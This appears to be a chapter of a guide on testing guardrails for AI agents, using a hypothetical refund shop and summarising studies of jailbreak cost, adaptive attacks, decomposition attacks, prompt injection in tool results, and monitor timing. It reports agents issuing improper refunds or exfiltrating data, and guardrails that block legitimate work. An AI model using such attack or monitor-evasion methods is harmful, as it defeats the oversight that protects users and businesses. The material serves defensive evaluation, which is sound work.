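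Random sampling badly understated what an expert could do. Only 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. But random sampling was good at showing where the guardrails were weak. Across the five domains for Grok and Gemini, average success rates for random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A company could reasonably use random sampling to decide where its guardrails need work, but not to estimate how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

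Judge errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If FAR.AI's judge missed about 24% of harmful responses, as it did in its validation sample, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% and only just qualify. At the judge's 33% miss rate for biology, the same attack would score 67% and fall below the threshold.

Biology is also the only domain in which FAR.AI's random search found no universal attack on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models' biology safeguards may well be better than their others, but a judge that misses a third of harmful responses could produce the same pattern. The judge's misses can't be the whole explanation, because ten expert-guided attacks qualified as universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Testers who use a high success threshold should still correct for the judge's misses first, or have people read the responses to attacks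 that fall just short of the threshold.

For the refund shop, sampling would take fairly little work. Staff could write a few dozen components, combine them at random, and test the combinations on a small set of improper refund goals. They should withhold some components from whoever trains the guardrail, so that part of the sample stays new. They should also record whether the guardrail blocked each attempt or the model refused it, because an attack that only the model stopped may succeed after the next change of model.

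### Putting a price on an attack

FAR.AI got the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal attacks it found. When it found none, it calculated a lower bound instead, using the same 3/n rule that applies to a test with no failures.

With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in that space are universal. Someone who drew attacks at random would therefore have to test more than about 330 on average to find a universal one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives a lower bound on the average cost. FAR.AI's formula uses the same reasoning but has more parts, including a discount for attacks that share components.

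*AI Security Leaderboard* calculates, with 95% confidence, that finding a universal attack, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200 on average. The paper describes this as the least an attacker will have to spend, but some attackers will be lucky and spend less. If 0.3% of attacks were universal, someone testing attacks at random would have about a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100.

The bound also depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had drawn 10,000 random attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times as high, with no change in the models. The report gives the same figure, $14,200, for every combination of model and domain where FAR.AI found nothing, including Grok 4.5 on biology. These figures therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either was harder to break than Grok on biology.

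The cost of finding an attack also depends on how the attacker searches. FAR.AI's fuller formula gives an estimated cost of $102 to find a universal chemical attack on Grok 4.5 if the attacker screens each attack on eight requests before testing it thoroughly, and $719 if the attacker skips the screening. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that the dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

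Even so, the price of finding an attack is useful because a company can compare it with what the attack is worth, which it can't do with a success rate alone. An improper refund at the shop is worth $60 on average. A reusable attack that costs $58 to find recovers its cost with the first refund. One that costs $14,200 needs 237 refunds, and the shop's staff should notice long before then.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the attacker's effort in computation instead of dollars. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses and plot the share of harmful goals it achieves against the average computation used per goal. From this plot, they read how much computation the attack needs to succeed on half of the goals. This allows a fair comparison between an attack that needs ten attempts with little computation each and one that needs ten attempts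 with far more. A success rate after ten attempts would treat the two as equal.

Researchers tried three methods of attack on ten small open models without guardrails. Moving from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion made the most expensive method 20 times as costly, but the cheapest only 2.8 times. The cheapest method still succeeded on 94% of goals against the larger model. Attackers can choose their method, so the figure to report is the cost of the cheapest one that works. Costs also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm within a single safety-trained model, so one figure for a whole system can hide the kinds of harm that cost less to elicit.

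After an extra round of safety training, one 4-billion-parameter model took more effort to break with two of the three methods, but the third method's success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, while the third method produces text that looks nothing like ordinary language. Changing the reference examples, as Tehabsim and colleagues did, also protected against one form of attack while increasing exposure to another.

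Ehghaghi and colleagues record the computation needed as infinite if an attack does not achieve half of the goals within ten steps. This is a poor label because it also applies to the model on which the attack achieved 36% of the goals. A finite lower bound, reported with the size of the test, is more informative. Neither computation nor FAR.AI's dollar figures include the attacker's time or the risk of losing an account, which could be the greater burden if a product closes suspicious accounts quickly.

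### Attackers who adapt

A static test uses attacks fixed in advance. It can show that a guardrail is weak, but a good result covers only those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks adapted to each defence got past 12 recently published defences, generally more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had often reported attack success rates near zero. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its first standard because searching for them against a live model is too expensive to repeat across so many attacks and requests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore passed a test that used only static attacks.

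To run an adaptive test, the shop would freeze the system and give the attacker exactly the access in the threat model, which here is the agent's replies and ten attempts per goal. The attacker can be a person, a program or a person using a program. The attacker should practise on one set of goals and be scored on another. Testers should keep a record of every attempt, including the failures, because the number of goals reached after one, three and ten attempts shows how quickly the defence fails.

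A second attacker with the same number of attempts but no feedback makes a useful control. Without it, testers can't tell whether the attacker succeeded by learning from refusals or simply by trying ten times. Here are invented results for 500 goals at the shop:

| Attacker | Goals reached after one attempt | After three | After ten | 95% interval after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no feedback | 5 | 6 | 8 (1.6%) | 0.8% to 3.1% |
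| Sees replies and adjusts | 5 | 10 | 19 (3.8%) | 2.4% to 5.9% |

The shop compares the upper end of the interval with its 5% limit. The system would pass against the attacker without feedback and fail against the one who adapts, although the two did equally well on their first attempts. If replies help the attacker this much, the shop could make its refusals less informative or refer an account to staff for review after a few blocked attempts, then run the test again.

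A low success rate can also mean that the attacker was weak. To check, testers should run the same attacker against the system with a guardrail switched off, or against an older version with a known weakness. If the attacker fails there too, the low success rate is very weak evidence that the current version is secure. Testers should also use several attackers with different methods and report the most successful one's result and budget, rather than an average across attackers.

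A confidence interval supports a narrower conclusion here than it would with a random sample of static attacks. If an attacker fails on all 500 goals, the shop can be confident that this attacker, with this budget, would succeed on less than about 1% of similar goals. The interval does not apply to a more skilled attacker, or to the same one after another month of practice. Testing more goals would not change this, so once the interval is narrow enough, the shop should spend the rest of its budget on better attackers.

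Limiting attempts in the live product does not always limit how much attackers can adapt, because they can develop an attack on a model that anyone can download and then use it elsewhere. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this by tuning attacks on a very small open model and sending them to a larger one, where the attacks succeeded on 15% of goals. Success rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more tuning on the small model would probably not have helped much. Tuning on a model more similar to the target might have worked better. The target had no guardrail.

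If any of the shop's guardrails can be downloaded, its adaptive test should therefore include an attacker who has practised on a private copy. Only that attacker's final attempts would reach the product, so a rule that counts blocked attempts might never trigger. The shop can make this attack harder by retraining the guardrail and keeping its own version private, but it would have to repeat the test to see how much that helps.

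## Testing guardrails on recorded agent runs

The refund agent may take 30 steps to settle one dispute. It looks up the order, examines the customer's photos, checks the delivery record and issues or refuses a refund. A run is the full record of that work, including every message, tool call and result. A guardrail can classify almost every step of a run correctly and still block too many honest customers, or flag a fraud only after the agent has paid the refund.

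The cheapest way to test for these problems is to record agent runs, label them and play them back to the guardrail. The agent doesn't run during the test, so every guardrail checks the same steps, and testers can repeat the test whenever a threshold changes.

### Three units of scoring

Testers can ask a guardrail for a verdict on a single step, on everything so far, or on the completed run:

| Unit | Question for the guardrail | Label the testers need | Decision it supports |
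|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Is the action the agent is about to take harmful? | One for each action | Blocking an action before it happens |
| Everything so far | Has this run become harmful yet? | The step at which harm begins | Stopping a run partway through |
| Completed run | Did anything harmful happen? | One for the whole run | Reviewing finished work or closing an account |

The unit of scoring is separate from how much the guardrail reads. For example, a guardrail can read the entire history but judge only the next action.

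*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores guardrails on completed runs. Language models generated its 1,000 runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns each. In some of them, a risk planted early takes effect several turns later. Only whole runs are labelled, not individual steps, so the benchmark cannot show whether a guardrail would have acted in time.

Even judging a completed run is hard. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but its precision implies that it flagged about 40% of the safe ones. AgentDoG, a guardrail built for agent runs, caught 89% and flagged about 61% of the safe ones. Its F1 score of 71.1 is only slightly better than the 66 it would get by flagging every run. Qwen3Guard, which Qwen trained on prompts and responses, caught 0.4% of the unsafe runs.

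*AgentDoG* (2026), the paper that introduced the guardrail, gives a formal definition of an unsafe run:

**a run is unsafe if and only if at least one of its steps is unsafe**

The definition covers tool calls and their results because an agent can do damage halfway through a run and finish with a harmless message. With this definition, testers can also score a guardrail that cannot read a whole run at once, by showing it one turn at a time and counting the run as flagged if it flags any turn. However, this method gives the guardrail a new chance to raise a false alarm at every turn, and the guardrail will miss harm that is visible only across several turns.

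A guardrail that gets better at judging completed runs can get worse at judging steps. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, compared AgentDoG with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the general model it was trained from. They also tested TS-Guard, which checks individual tool calls, and their own guardrail, StepGuard, which they trained on both tasks. These are the average F1 scores:

| Guardrail | Completed runs | Single steps |
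|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.3 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| TS-Guard | 58.4 | 79.9 |
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 84.1 |

AgentDoG's training raised its score by 14.5 points on completed runs but lowered it by 8.1 points on individual steps. Overblocking probably explains the drop. In a separate analysis of errors, AgentDoG was right on 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones. A model trained to find anything dangerous in a run may flag a planted instruction as soon as it appears, even if the agent's next action ignores it. TS-Guard has the opposite weakness, scoring well on steps but poorly on completed runs.

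StepGuard did well on both, but its training data gave it some advantage. Zheng and colleagues generated that data by sampling tools and types of risk in the same way as ATBench, one of the three test sets in the completed-run average. Their test on risks left out of training is more convincing. A version trained on two of the eight sources of risk scored 78.1 on the other six, compared with 80.7 for a version trained on all eight.

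The format of a case can matter as much as the unit of scoring. Pham and colleagues found that AgentDoG did well on ATBench but worse on tests with unfamiliar written policies. PolicyGuard-4B, a guardrail trained to detect policy violations, did well on a policy test but failed on ATBench. To reduce this problem, Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 public safety cases in several formats, including a conversation, an agent run and a run with several agents, and trained a small Qwen3Guard model to treat the formats alike. Its F1 on ATBench rose by 57 points, while its scores on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed. The gain sounds larger than it is, because a guardrail that had flagged nothing could gain 66 points by flagging everything. Rewriting cases in several formats is also a good way to test a guardrail. The shop could present the same fraud as a single message, a long conversation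 and an agent run, and see whether the verdict changes.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags a share f of harmless steps, and any flag stops the run. If its errors are independent, its chance of stopping a harmless run of n steps follows the same formula as an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts:

**share of harmless runs flagged = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

With a false alarm rate of 1% per step and 50 steps, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. The table gives the result for other rates and lengths:

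| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

To keep the shop within its 1% limit on false alarms in 30-step runs, the guardrails could wrongly flag only about one in 3,000 harmless steps. Confirming a rate that low would take about 9,000 independent harmless steps with no false alarms.

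Steps in a real run are not independent, however, because most of what a guardrail reads at step 20 was already there at step 19. A phrase that set it off once will probably set it off again. Agents also repeat the same kinds of tool call. An honest customer who mentions a stolen card might trigger ten flags in one conversation, while most conversations trigger none. If runs last 50 steps and 1% of steps raise a false alarm, the share of runs affected could be anywhere from 1%, if every step in those runs is flagged, to 50%, if no run has more than one false alarm. Testers can find the true figure only by counting the runs with at least one.

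The shop can avoid the problem by choosing its threshold from whole runs. For each acceptable conversation, it records the highest score the guardrail gives at any step, then picks a threshold that only 0.5% of those highest scores reach. This accounts for any relationship between steps without having to model it. Long conversations, as a group, still have to meet the budget on their own.

A guardrail could also require two flags before stopping a run. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, this would cut the share of harmless 50-step runs stopped by mistake from 39.5% to 8.9%. The real improvement would be smaller because false flags come in clusters. The second flag may also arrive after the agent has paid the money.

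False alarms also make a guardrail look better at catching harm. A guardrail that flagged 1% of steps at random would be credited with catching about 39.5% of harmful runs with 50 steps. To detect this, testers need to know when each flag came.

### Whether the flag comes in time

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) studied when guardrails detect harm in runs by coding agents. They labelled the step at which each harmful run first departed from its authorised task, for example by copying secret data to an outside address. Guardrails then read the runs one step at a time, without seeing later steps.

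One guardrail used 847 text patterns. In a final test on 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs, it flagged 86.1% of the harmful runs and 77.8% of the harmless ones. In the harmful runs, its first flag came an average of five steps before the harm, and most of these flags were false alarms in runs that happened to go wrong later.

To separate these from real detections, Felicia and colleagues define an early intervention rate:

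**early intervention rate = harmful runs first flagged from the first harmful step to k steps after it ÷ all harmful runs flagged**

They usually set k to 3. A flag before the first harmful step gets no credit. The rate also leaves out runs that the guardrail never flagged, so one that flagged a single harmful run on time and missed all the others would score a perfect 1. Multiplying the rate by the share of harmful runs flagged corrects for this, as in the last column:

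| Guardrail | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Share of all harmful runs flagged early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| o4-mini as judge | 88% | 0.9% | 0.97 | 85% |

The o4-mini judge has a higher early intervention rate than the other judge but misses more harmful runs, so the two catch the same share of harmful runs early. Both are far better than the text patterns, whose timing is no better than picking a step at random.

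A window of three steps is too generous for a refund. If the guardrail checks each action before the software executes it, a flag on the harmful step stops the payment, but a flag one step later does not. The shop already counts a block after the harm as a miss, which amounts to a window of zero for any step that pays out money. Widening the window also raised the GPT-4.1-mini judge's score, from 0.34 with one step to 0.59 with three and 0.91 with ten, on a larger set of runs that Felicia and colleagues used for development.

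Early intervention also became less common as runs got longer. On the development runs, the judge's rate fell from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. Part of this fall occurs because short runs have few steps left once the harm begins, so almost any flag after that point lands within the window. The text patterns flagged at close to random times, and their rate also fell, from 0.34 to 0.18. The judge's rate was about twice theirs in short runs and 2.6 times theirs in long ones. Long runs give a guardrail more chances to flag at the wrong moment, but these figures are weak evidence that the judge is worse at interpreting long runs.

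Felicia and colleagues also varied how much history the judge read. The judge's early intervention rate was 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with the previous five steps added, and 0.55 with the full history. They conclude that irrelevant early steps dilute the signal. This may be true, but each rate comes from fewer than 400 detected runs, so the 0.04 drop with the full history could easily be due to chance. The full history was also never longer than 20 steps. The judge flagged 36.4% of the harmless development runs used for this comparison, far more than in the final test, so it is unclear whether the result would hold there.

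Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* that a guardrail should read the whole run, because evidence of harm may appear in only a few steps, have its effect much later, or become worrying only in combination with other steps. Their guardrail compresses the run into a short internal summary, then reads the summary alongside the original. On LongSafety, a test of safety in long conversations, its score fell only from 79% to 76% as the context grew, while the score of MAGE, which updates a memory as each step arrives, fell from 78% to 55%. However, a guardrail that has to approve a payment at step 12 cannot wait to read the rest of the run.

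The two results may differ because they involve different harms. An agent that emails a password file to a stranger reveals the harm in one action, and older steps may only distract the guardrail. When a fraud builds up over a long conversation, the guardrail may need those older steps to detect it. The shop should test short and full histories on both kinds of harm before choosing. Full histories also take more compute, since a guardrail that rereads the full history at each of 50 steps reads 1,275 steps in total. For some frauds, the guardrail may need only a few recorded facts, such as the amount already refunded to the account.

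### Harm spread over harmless-looking steps

Staff handle only refunds above $200, so a customer trying to steal $600 might request four $150 refunds, each with an ordinary-looking reason. Researchers call this a decomposition attack because the attacker splits a harmful goal into parts that each look acceptable.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks that a language model had divided into an average of six subtasks each. As a check on the dataset, three guardrails read every subtask separately. They labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign, and people who reviewed a sample of 150 agreed with nearly all of the labels. This result is not a guardrail failure, because a guardrail that reads only a harmless subtask should allow it.

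The agents themselves were no better at detecting harm split across subtasks. Six of the seven refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when they received them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when they received them in parts. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after every subtask, as if the attacker had used several accounts. A guardrail that read the whole current conversation would have had the same problem, because each conversation contained only one subtask. Testers therefore have to decide whether the guardrail should read the history of the conversation, the account or all recent changes to a shared database, and give it only the records that the live system would keep.

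Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, tested whether guardrails flag more harmful tasks when they read the steps together. They wrote 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer. They gave Llama Guard 3 and three sizes of Qwen3Guard the description of the first step, then the first two steps together, and so on. With only the first step, no guardrail flagged more than 4.11% of the tasks. With all the steps, the best, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 27.03%, and the Qwen3Guard models flagged between 15% and 17%.

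These four guardrails read only the task descriptions, so one that checked the agent's actions might have done better. Feng and colleagues also had a language model judge the recorded actions of one agent model in three software frameworks. It found harm after the first step in 23% to 34% of cases. The judge was given the attacker's goal, which may have made it find harm more readily, but the tool calls probably contained evidence that the descriptions lacked.

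It is also unclear how much of the rise from 4% to 27% came from detecting how the steps fit together. Longer text contains more that could trigger a guardrail, and Feng and colleagues do not report how often it flagged harmless sequences of the same length. Llama Guard 3 flagged a higher share of tasks at four steps (35%) than with all the steps, but only because the four-step figure leaves out tasks with fewer than four steps.

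*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) adds harmless runs and labels for timing. The benchmark has about 6,200 recorded conversations and covers decomposition and prompt injection. Each harmful run has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when a tool call completes the attacker's goal. In one run, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A guardrail gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls within the harm window.

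These are results for guardrails that all used the same model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless runs:

| What the guardrail does | Decomposition: flagged | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: flagged | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and judges the agent's current message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads the conversation so far and judges the intent of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | Cannot meet the limit | Cannot meet the limit |
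| Reads the conversation so far and judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extracts quotes from the conversation and judges those | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

On decomposition attacks, the guardrail that judged the tasks together flagged the most runs but had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The timing figures in the table are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each figure on the same runs used for scoring. Choosing thresholds on separate runs lowered the decomposition figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

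Early flags can be correct. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of them and found only one that came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. Many of the others came while the agent was doing preparatory work. A shop would usually be glad to stop a fraud at that stage, so scoring these flags zero seems too harsh. The start of the window is also uncertain, because language models chose it, and in a check on 40 runs two of them picked exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. Testers should report early, timely and late flags separately, then use harmless runs to find out whether the early ones were justified.

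### Matching each harmful run with a harmless one

Suppose two runs share their first 20 steps, after which one agent issues an improper refund and the other refuses it. A guardrail that flags step 12 would have stopped both. It would have prevented the improper refund, but nothing up to that step distinguished the two runs.

Matched runs also reveal guardrails that react to the wrong evidence. In the harmless injection runs of Pramod and colleagues, the agent ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. The guardrail that judged the tasks together ranked a harmful run above a harmless one only 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Even at its strictest usable threshold, it flagged 63% of the harmless runs. When the guardrail judged the agent's actions instead, it ranked the harmful run higher 98.5% of the time. If the harmless runs had contained no planted instructions,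 the weaker version could have scored well just by detecting those instructions in the harmful runs.

Runs in which the agent refuses are harder to classify. Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 paired runs by copying harmful runs up to a chosen point and having the agent refuse there. Where the agent refused before doing anything harmful, guardrails that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the refusal runs on most models, even though their thresholds kept false alarms on ordinary harmless runs to at most 10%.

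Whether a flag on a refused request is a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. Blocking the conversation achieves nothing, because the agent has already refused, but sending the account to the shop's staff for review may be sensible, since the customer did try to commit fraud. Testers should therefore give these runs one label for blocking and another for account review.

Zheng and colleagues generate several harmless alternatives for each unsafe run. Two keep the unsafe run's opening steps, but the agent either refuses the risky action or finds a safe way to finish the task. A separate run uses the same tools for an ordinary purpose. Adding such runs to StepGuard's training raised its F1 on one set of single steps from 69.2 to 75.2.

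The choice of harmless runs can reverse a comparison between guardrails and lead a buyer to choose the wrong one. On Felicia and colleagues' development runs, the text patterns flagged 18.6% of harmless runs and the GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged 36.4%. On the final test, the patterns flagged 77.8% and the judge flagged 5.6%. The harmless development runs were unusually easy for the patterns because Felicia and colleagues had developed the patterns using the same templates.

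The refund shop can build its own matched runs from 500 acceptable conversations of at least 30 steps. It picks a point in each conversation and writes two continuations, one in which the agent pays an improper refund and one in which it handles the same request correctly. The guardrails then read each version one step at a time, at fixed thresholds. Here are invented results:

| When the guardrails first block | Harmful version | Harmless version |
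|---|---|---|
| Before the versions differ | 18 | 18 |
| After they differ, and before any improper payment | 456 | 21 |
| After the improper payment | 14 | – |
| Never | 12 | 461 |

The guardrails missed the fraud in 26 of 482 runs (5.4%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 7.8%), so they fail the shop's 5% limit. The misses are 12 completed runs and 14 late blocks. The count excludes the 18 runs that the guardrails stopped before the versions differed, because there was no fraud to detect yet. If the shop counted only completed runs as misses, it would record 12 in 500 (2.4%, with an interval of 1.4% to 4.2%), and the guardrails would pass.

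To check its 1% limit on false alarms, the shop still needs about 2,600 ordinary long conversations, which may take several weeks to collect.

### What recorded runs leave out

A recording has to include everything the guardrail reads in live use. OpenAI's monitor for misbehaviour reads the agent's written reasoning, so a log of only messages and tool calls would not test it properly. A probe needs the model's activations. Testers can get these by running the model over the recorded text, but they may differ from those in live use if another model wrote the text.

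Language models wrote most of the runs in these benchmarks. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, a single Gemma model completed every run and invented the tool results it needed. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that their runs are cleaner than production logs, which contain failed calls, duplicate records and long stretches of irrelevant text. Harm may be easier for a guardrail to detect without that clutter. The shop has plenty of real, acceptable conversations to use as openings, so it only has to write the endings.

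Recorded attacks are also static, and Pramod and colleagues warn that a good result on their benchmark does not establish robustness to someone trying to avoid detection. Testers choose how many harmful runs to include, so their proportion does not indicate how often a live agent will cause harm. Li and colleagues make the same point about ATBench, which measures guardrails and not the agents they monitor.

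The most serious limit of recorded runs is that they cannot show how an agent would react to being blocked. If a guardrail blocks an improper $150 refund at step 31, the rest of the recording still shows what happened after the agent paid it. The shop cannot learn whether the live agent would have apologised, asked a member of staff for help or tried to issue the same refund another way.

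## Testing guardrails inside a running agent

To see how an agent reacts to a block, testers have to connect the guardrail to a working agent and let its verdicts affect the run.

A guardrail can judge single actions well and still make little difference to how tasks end. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a general model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as a guardrail for an agent that operates a desktop computer, first on separate actions and then during live tasks. The model correctly labelled 79.9% of 324 separate actions as "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". The live test had 45 ordinary tasks with a trap in the environment. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history worth keeping.

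Without the guardrail, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and broke a safety condition in the other 17. With the guardrail, it again finished 28 safely and broke a condition in 15, and the guardrail stopped the other two runs. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one that had been safe without it.

The choice of cases explains part of this disappointing result. The guardrail was right on only half of the 58 actions from tasks with traps, so a recorded test with better-matched cases would have given some warning. But that test could not have shown which blocks would lead the agent to finish safely and which would end the task.

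### Setting up a live test

The refund shop needs a copy of its order database, payment system and mailbox that it can reset to the same state before every run. Otherwise a refund issued in one run could make the same request improper in the next.

Each task should have a clean version and an attacked version. In the clean version, a customer asks for a refund on a broken lamp and attaches an invoice. In the attacked version, the invoice also contains an instruction to pay a different account. The customer's request is the same in both, so the shop can see whether the guardrails stop the planted instruction and whether the customer still gets the refund. When the customer is the attacker, the two versions are a proper request and an improper one about the same order.

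The shop then runs both versions with the guardrails on and off, keeping the agent's model, instructions, tools and step limit the same. It should choose tasks whose clean versions the agent can complete without guardrails. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan did this, so their agent is unlikely to have failed simply because the tasks were too hard.

Agents rarely do a task exactly the same way twice, so one run per condition is not enough. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that checks tool calls against formal rules, using simulated customer-service tasks. When the guardrail blocked a call, the agent learned only that the call had not gone through in one condition, and also received the broken rule and a hint in another. The largest model completed 75.9% of tasks with the bare refusal and 71.2% with the hint. It solved 43 tasks only in the bare-refusal condition,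 but in 35 of those it never received a refusal in the hint condition, so the hint can't have caused those 35 failures. With one run per task in each condition, chance differences like these are easy to mistake for an effect of the guardrail.

The shop might therefore run each of 100 tasks five times in each condition and resample whole tasks to calculate confidence intervals, as it would for variants of the same goal.

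The script that checks the final state and the action log needs to test separately whether the agent completed the customer's task and whether it caused harm, because an agent can do both. Labels for individual steps can then help explain why a run went wrong.

### Measuring harm and lost work

An October 2026 study of embodied agents, which control robots, defines measures that work equally well for software. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, count what happens in the environment as well as what the guardrail flags. Here are their measures with invented results for the shop, from 500 attacked runs and 500 clean runs in each condition:

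| Measure | Definition | Guardrails off | Guardrails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm completed | Attacked runs that achieve the attacker's goal | 140 (28%) | 20 (4%) |
| Bypass rate | Attacked runs in which no guardrail intervenes | – | 90 (18%) |
| Harmless tasks wrongly stopped | Clean runs in which a guardrail intervenes | – | 40 (8%) |
| Task completion | Clean runs that finish the customer's task | 430 (86%) | 405 (81%) |
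| Added delay | Average time, relative to no guardrails | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Only 13 of the 90 runs that bypassed the guardrails ended in harm. In the other 77, the agent ignored the planted instruction or failed to carry it out. The other seven harmful runs are more worrying because a guardrail did intervene, but too late or without preventing a second attempt.

The agent recovered from 15 of the 40 wrongful stops and finished the task. The other 25 account for the fall in task completion. Many of the clean invoices contain legitimate instructions, which makes them unusually hard to judge. The 8% therefore can't be compared with the shop's 1% limit for ordinary traffic.

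### Results for household robots

Wang and colleagues tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot, using 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous instructions under five kinds of jailbreak. One was EMBGuard, a classifier that Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, trained to recognise physical dangers. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the robot's planner:

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Harm completed | Safe tasks wrongly stopped | Safe tasks completed |
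|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules, checks each action) | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (reads the plan as text) | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard (reads the plan as text) | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe (a language model checks each action) | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe allowed the least harm, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its checking every action just before execution. A simpler explanation is that it stopped almost everything. A guardrail that stopped 91% of runs at random, before they did anything, would leave harm in about 4.3% of attacked runs, slightly less than RoboSafe did.

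Llama Guard did much better when it read the request instead of the plan. It stopped only 2.7% of safe tasks and cut harm to 20.1%. It may have done so partly by detecting the wording of the attacks, because the safe requests were not disguised. It missed 24% of requests under an attack that adds an obvious override, but 67% under one that rewords the request in innocent language.

Testers need to define "intervene" carefully, as the results for RoboGuard show. RoboGuard sends a rejected plan back to the agent for revision. It had a bypass rate of 82.1%, yet harm fell from 47.7% to 23.9%. Wang and colleagues say that replanning steers the agent away from harm even when RoboGuard initially misses the violation. But if a bypass means that RoboGuard never intervened, it intervened in only 17.9% of runs, too few to account for a fall of about 24 percentage points. The bypass figure probably includes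 runs in which RoboGuard rejected one plan and accepted a revised one. Testers should separately report runs with no intervention, runs with a revision and runs that ended in a block.

RoboSafe made safe tasks take 4.45 times as long on average. Even on safe tasks, comparing times favours guardrails that block a lot, because blocked runs end early. One version of EMBGuard appeared to make the robot slightly faster than with no guardrail. A better measure of delay would use only tasks that the agent finishes both with and without the guardrail.

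Wang and colleagues repeated everything with a second planner, DeepSeek-V3.2. All 12 guardrail configurations kept the same rank on the averaged measures. But the bypass rate of MADRA, in which several language models debate each request, rose from 22% to 48%, and harm rose from 13% to 25%. A company that changes its agent's model should therefore repeat the live test, even if the guardrails stay the same.

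### Defences that block useful work

Many agent tasks depend on instructions from outside sources. To pay a bill, for example, an agent may have to follow an email telling it to enter a one-time code. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark of 60 such tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, which it combines with planted instructions to make 560 attacked cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan partway through and follow at least one legitimate instruction from its environment.

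These are results for several defences with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PromptGuard 2 and PIGuard are classifiers that look for planted instructions in tool results. PIGuard often mistook helpful instructions for malicious ones. PromptGuard 2 did no damage on clean tasks, but when it detected a planted instruction, it discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed. Testing only on clean tasks would not reveal this problem, so the shop should also measure how often customers get what they asked for in attacked runs.

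CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside. This blocked every attack but also kept the agent from completing any task. DRIFT also starts from a plan but can revise its limits during the run, which preserved about half of the agent's usefulness.

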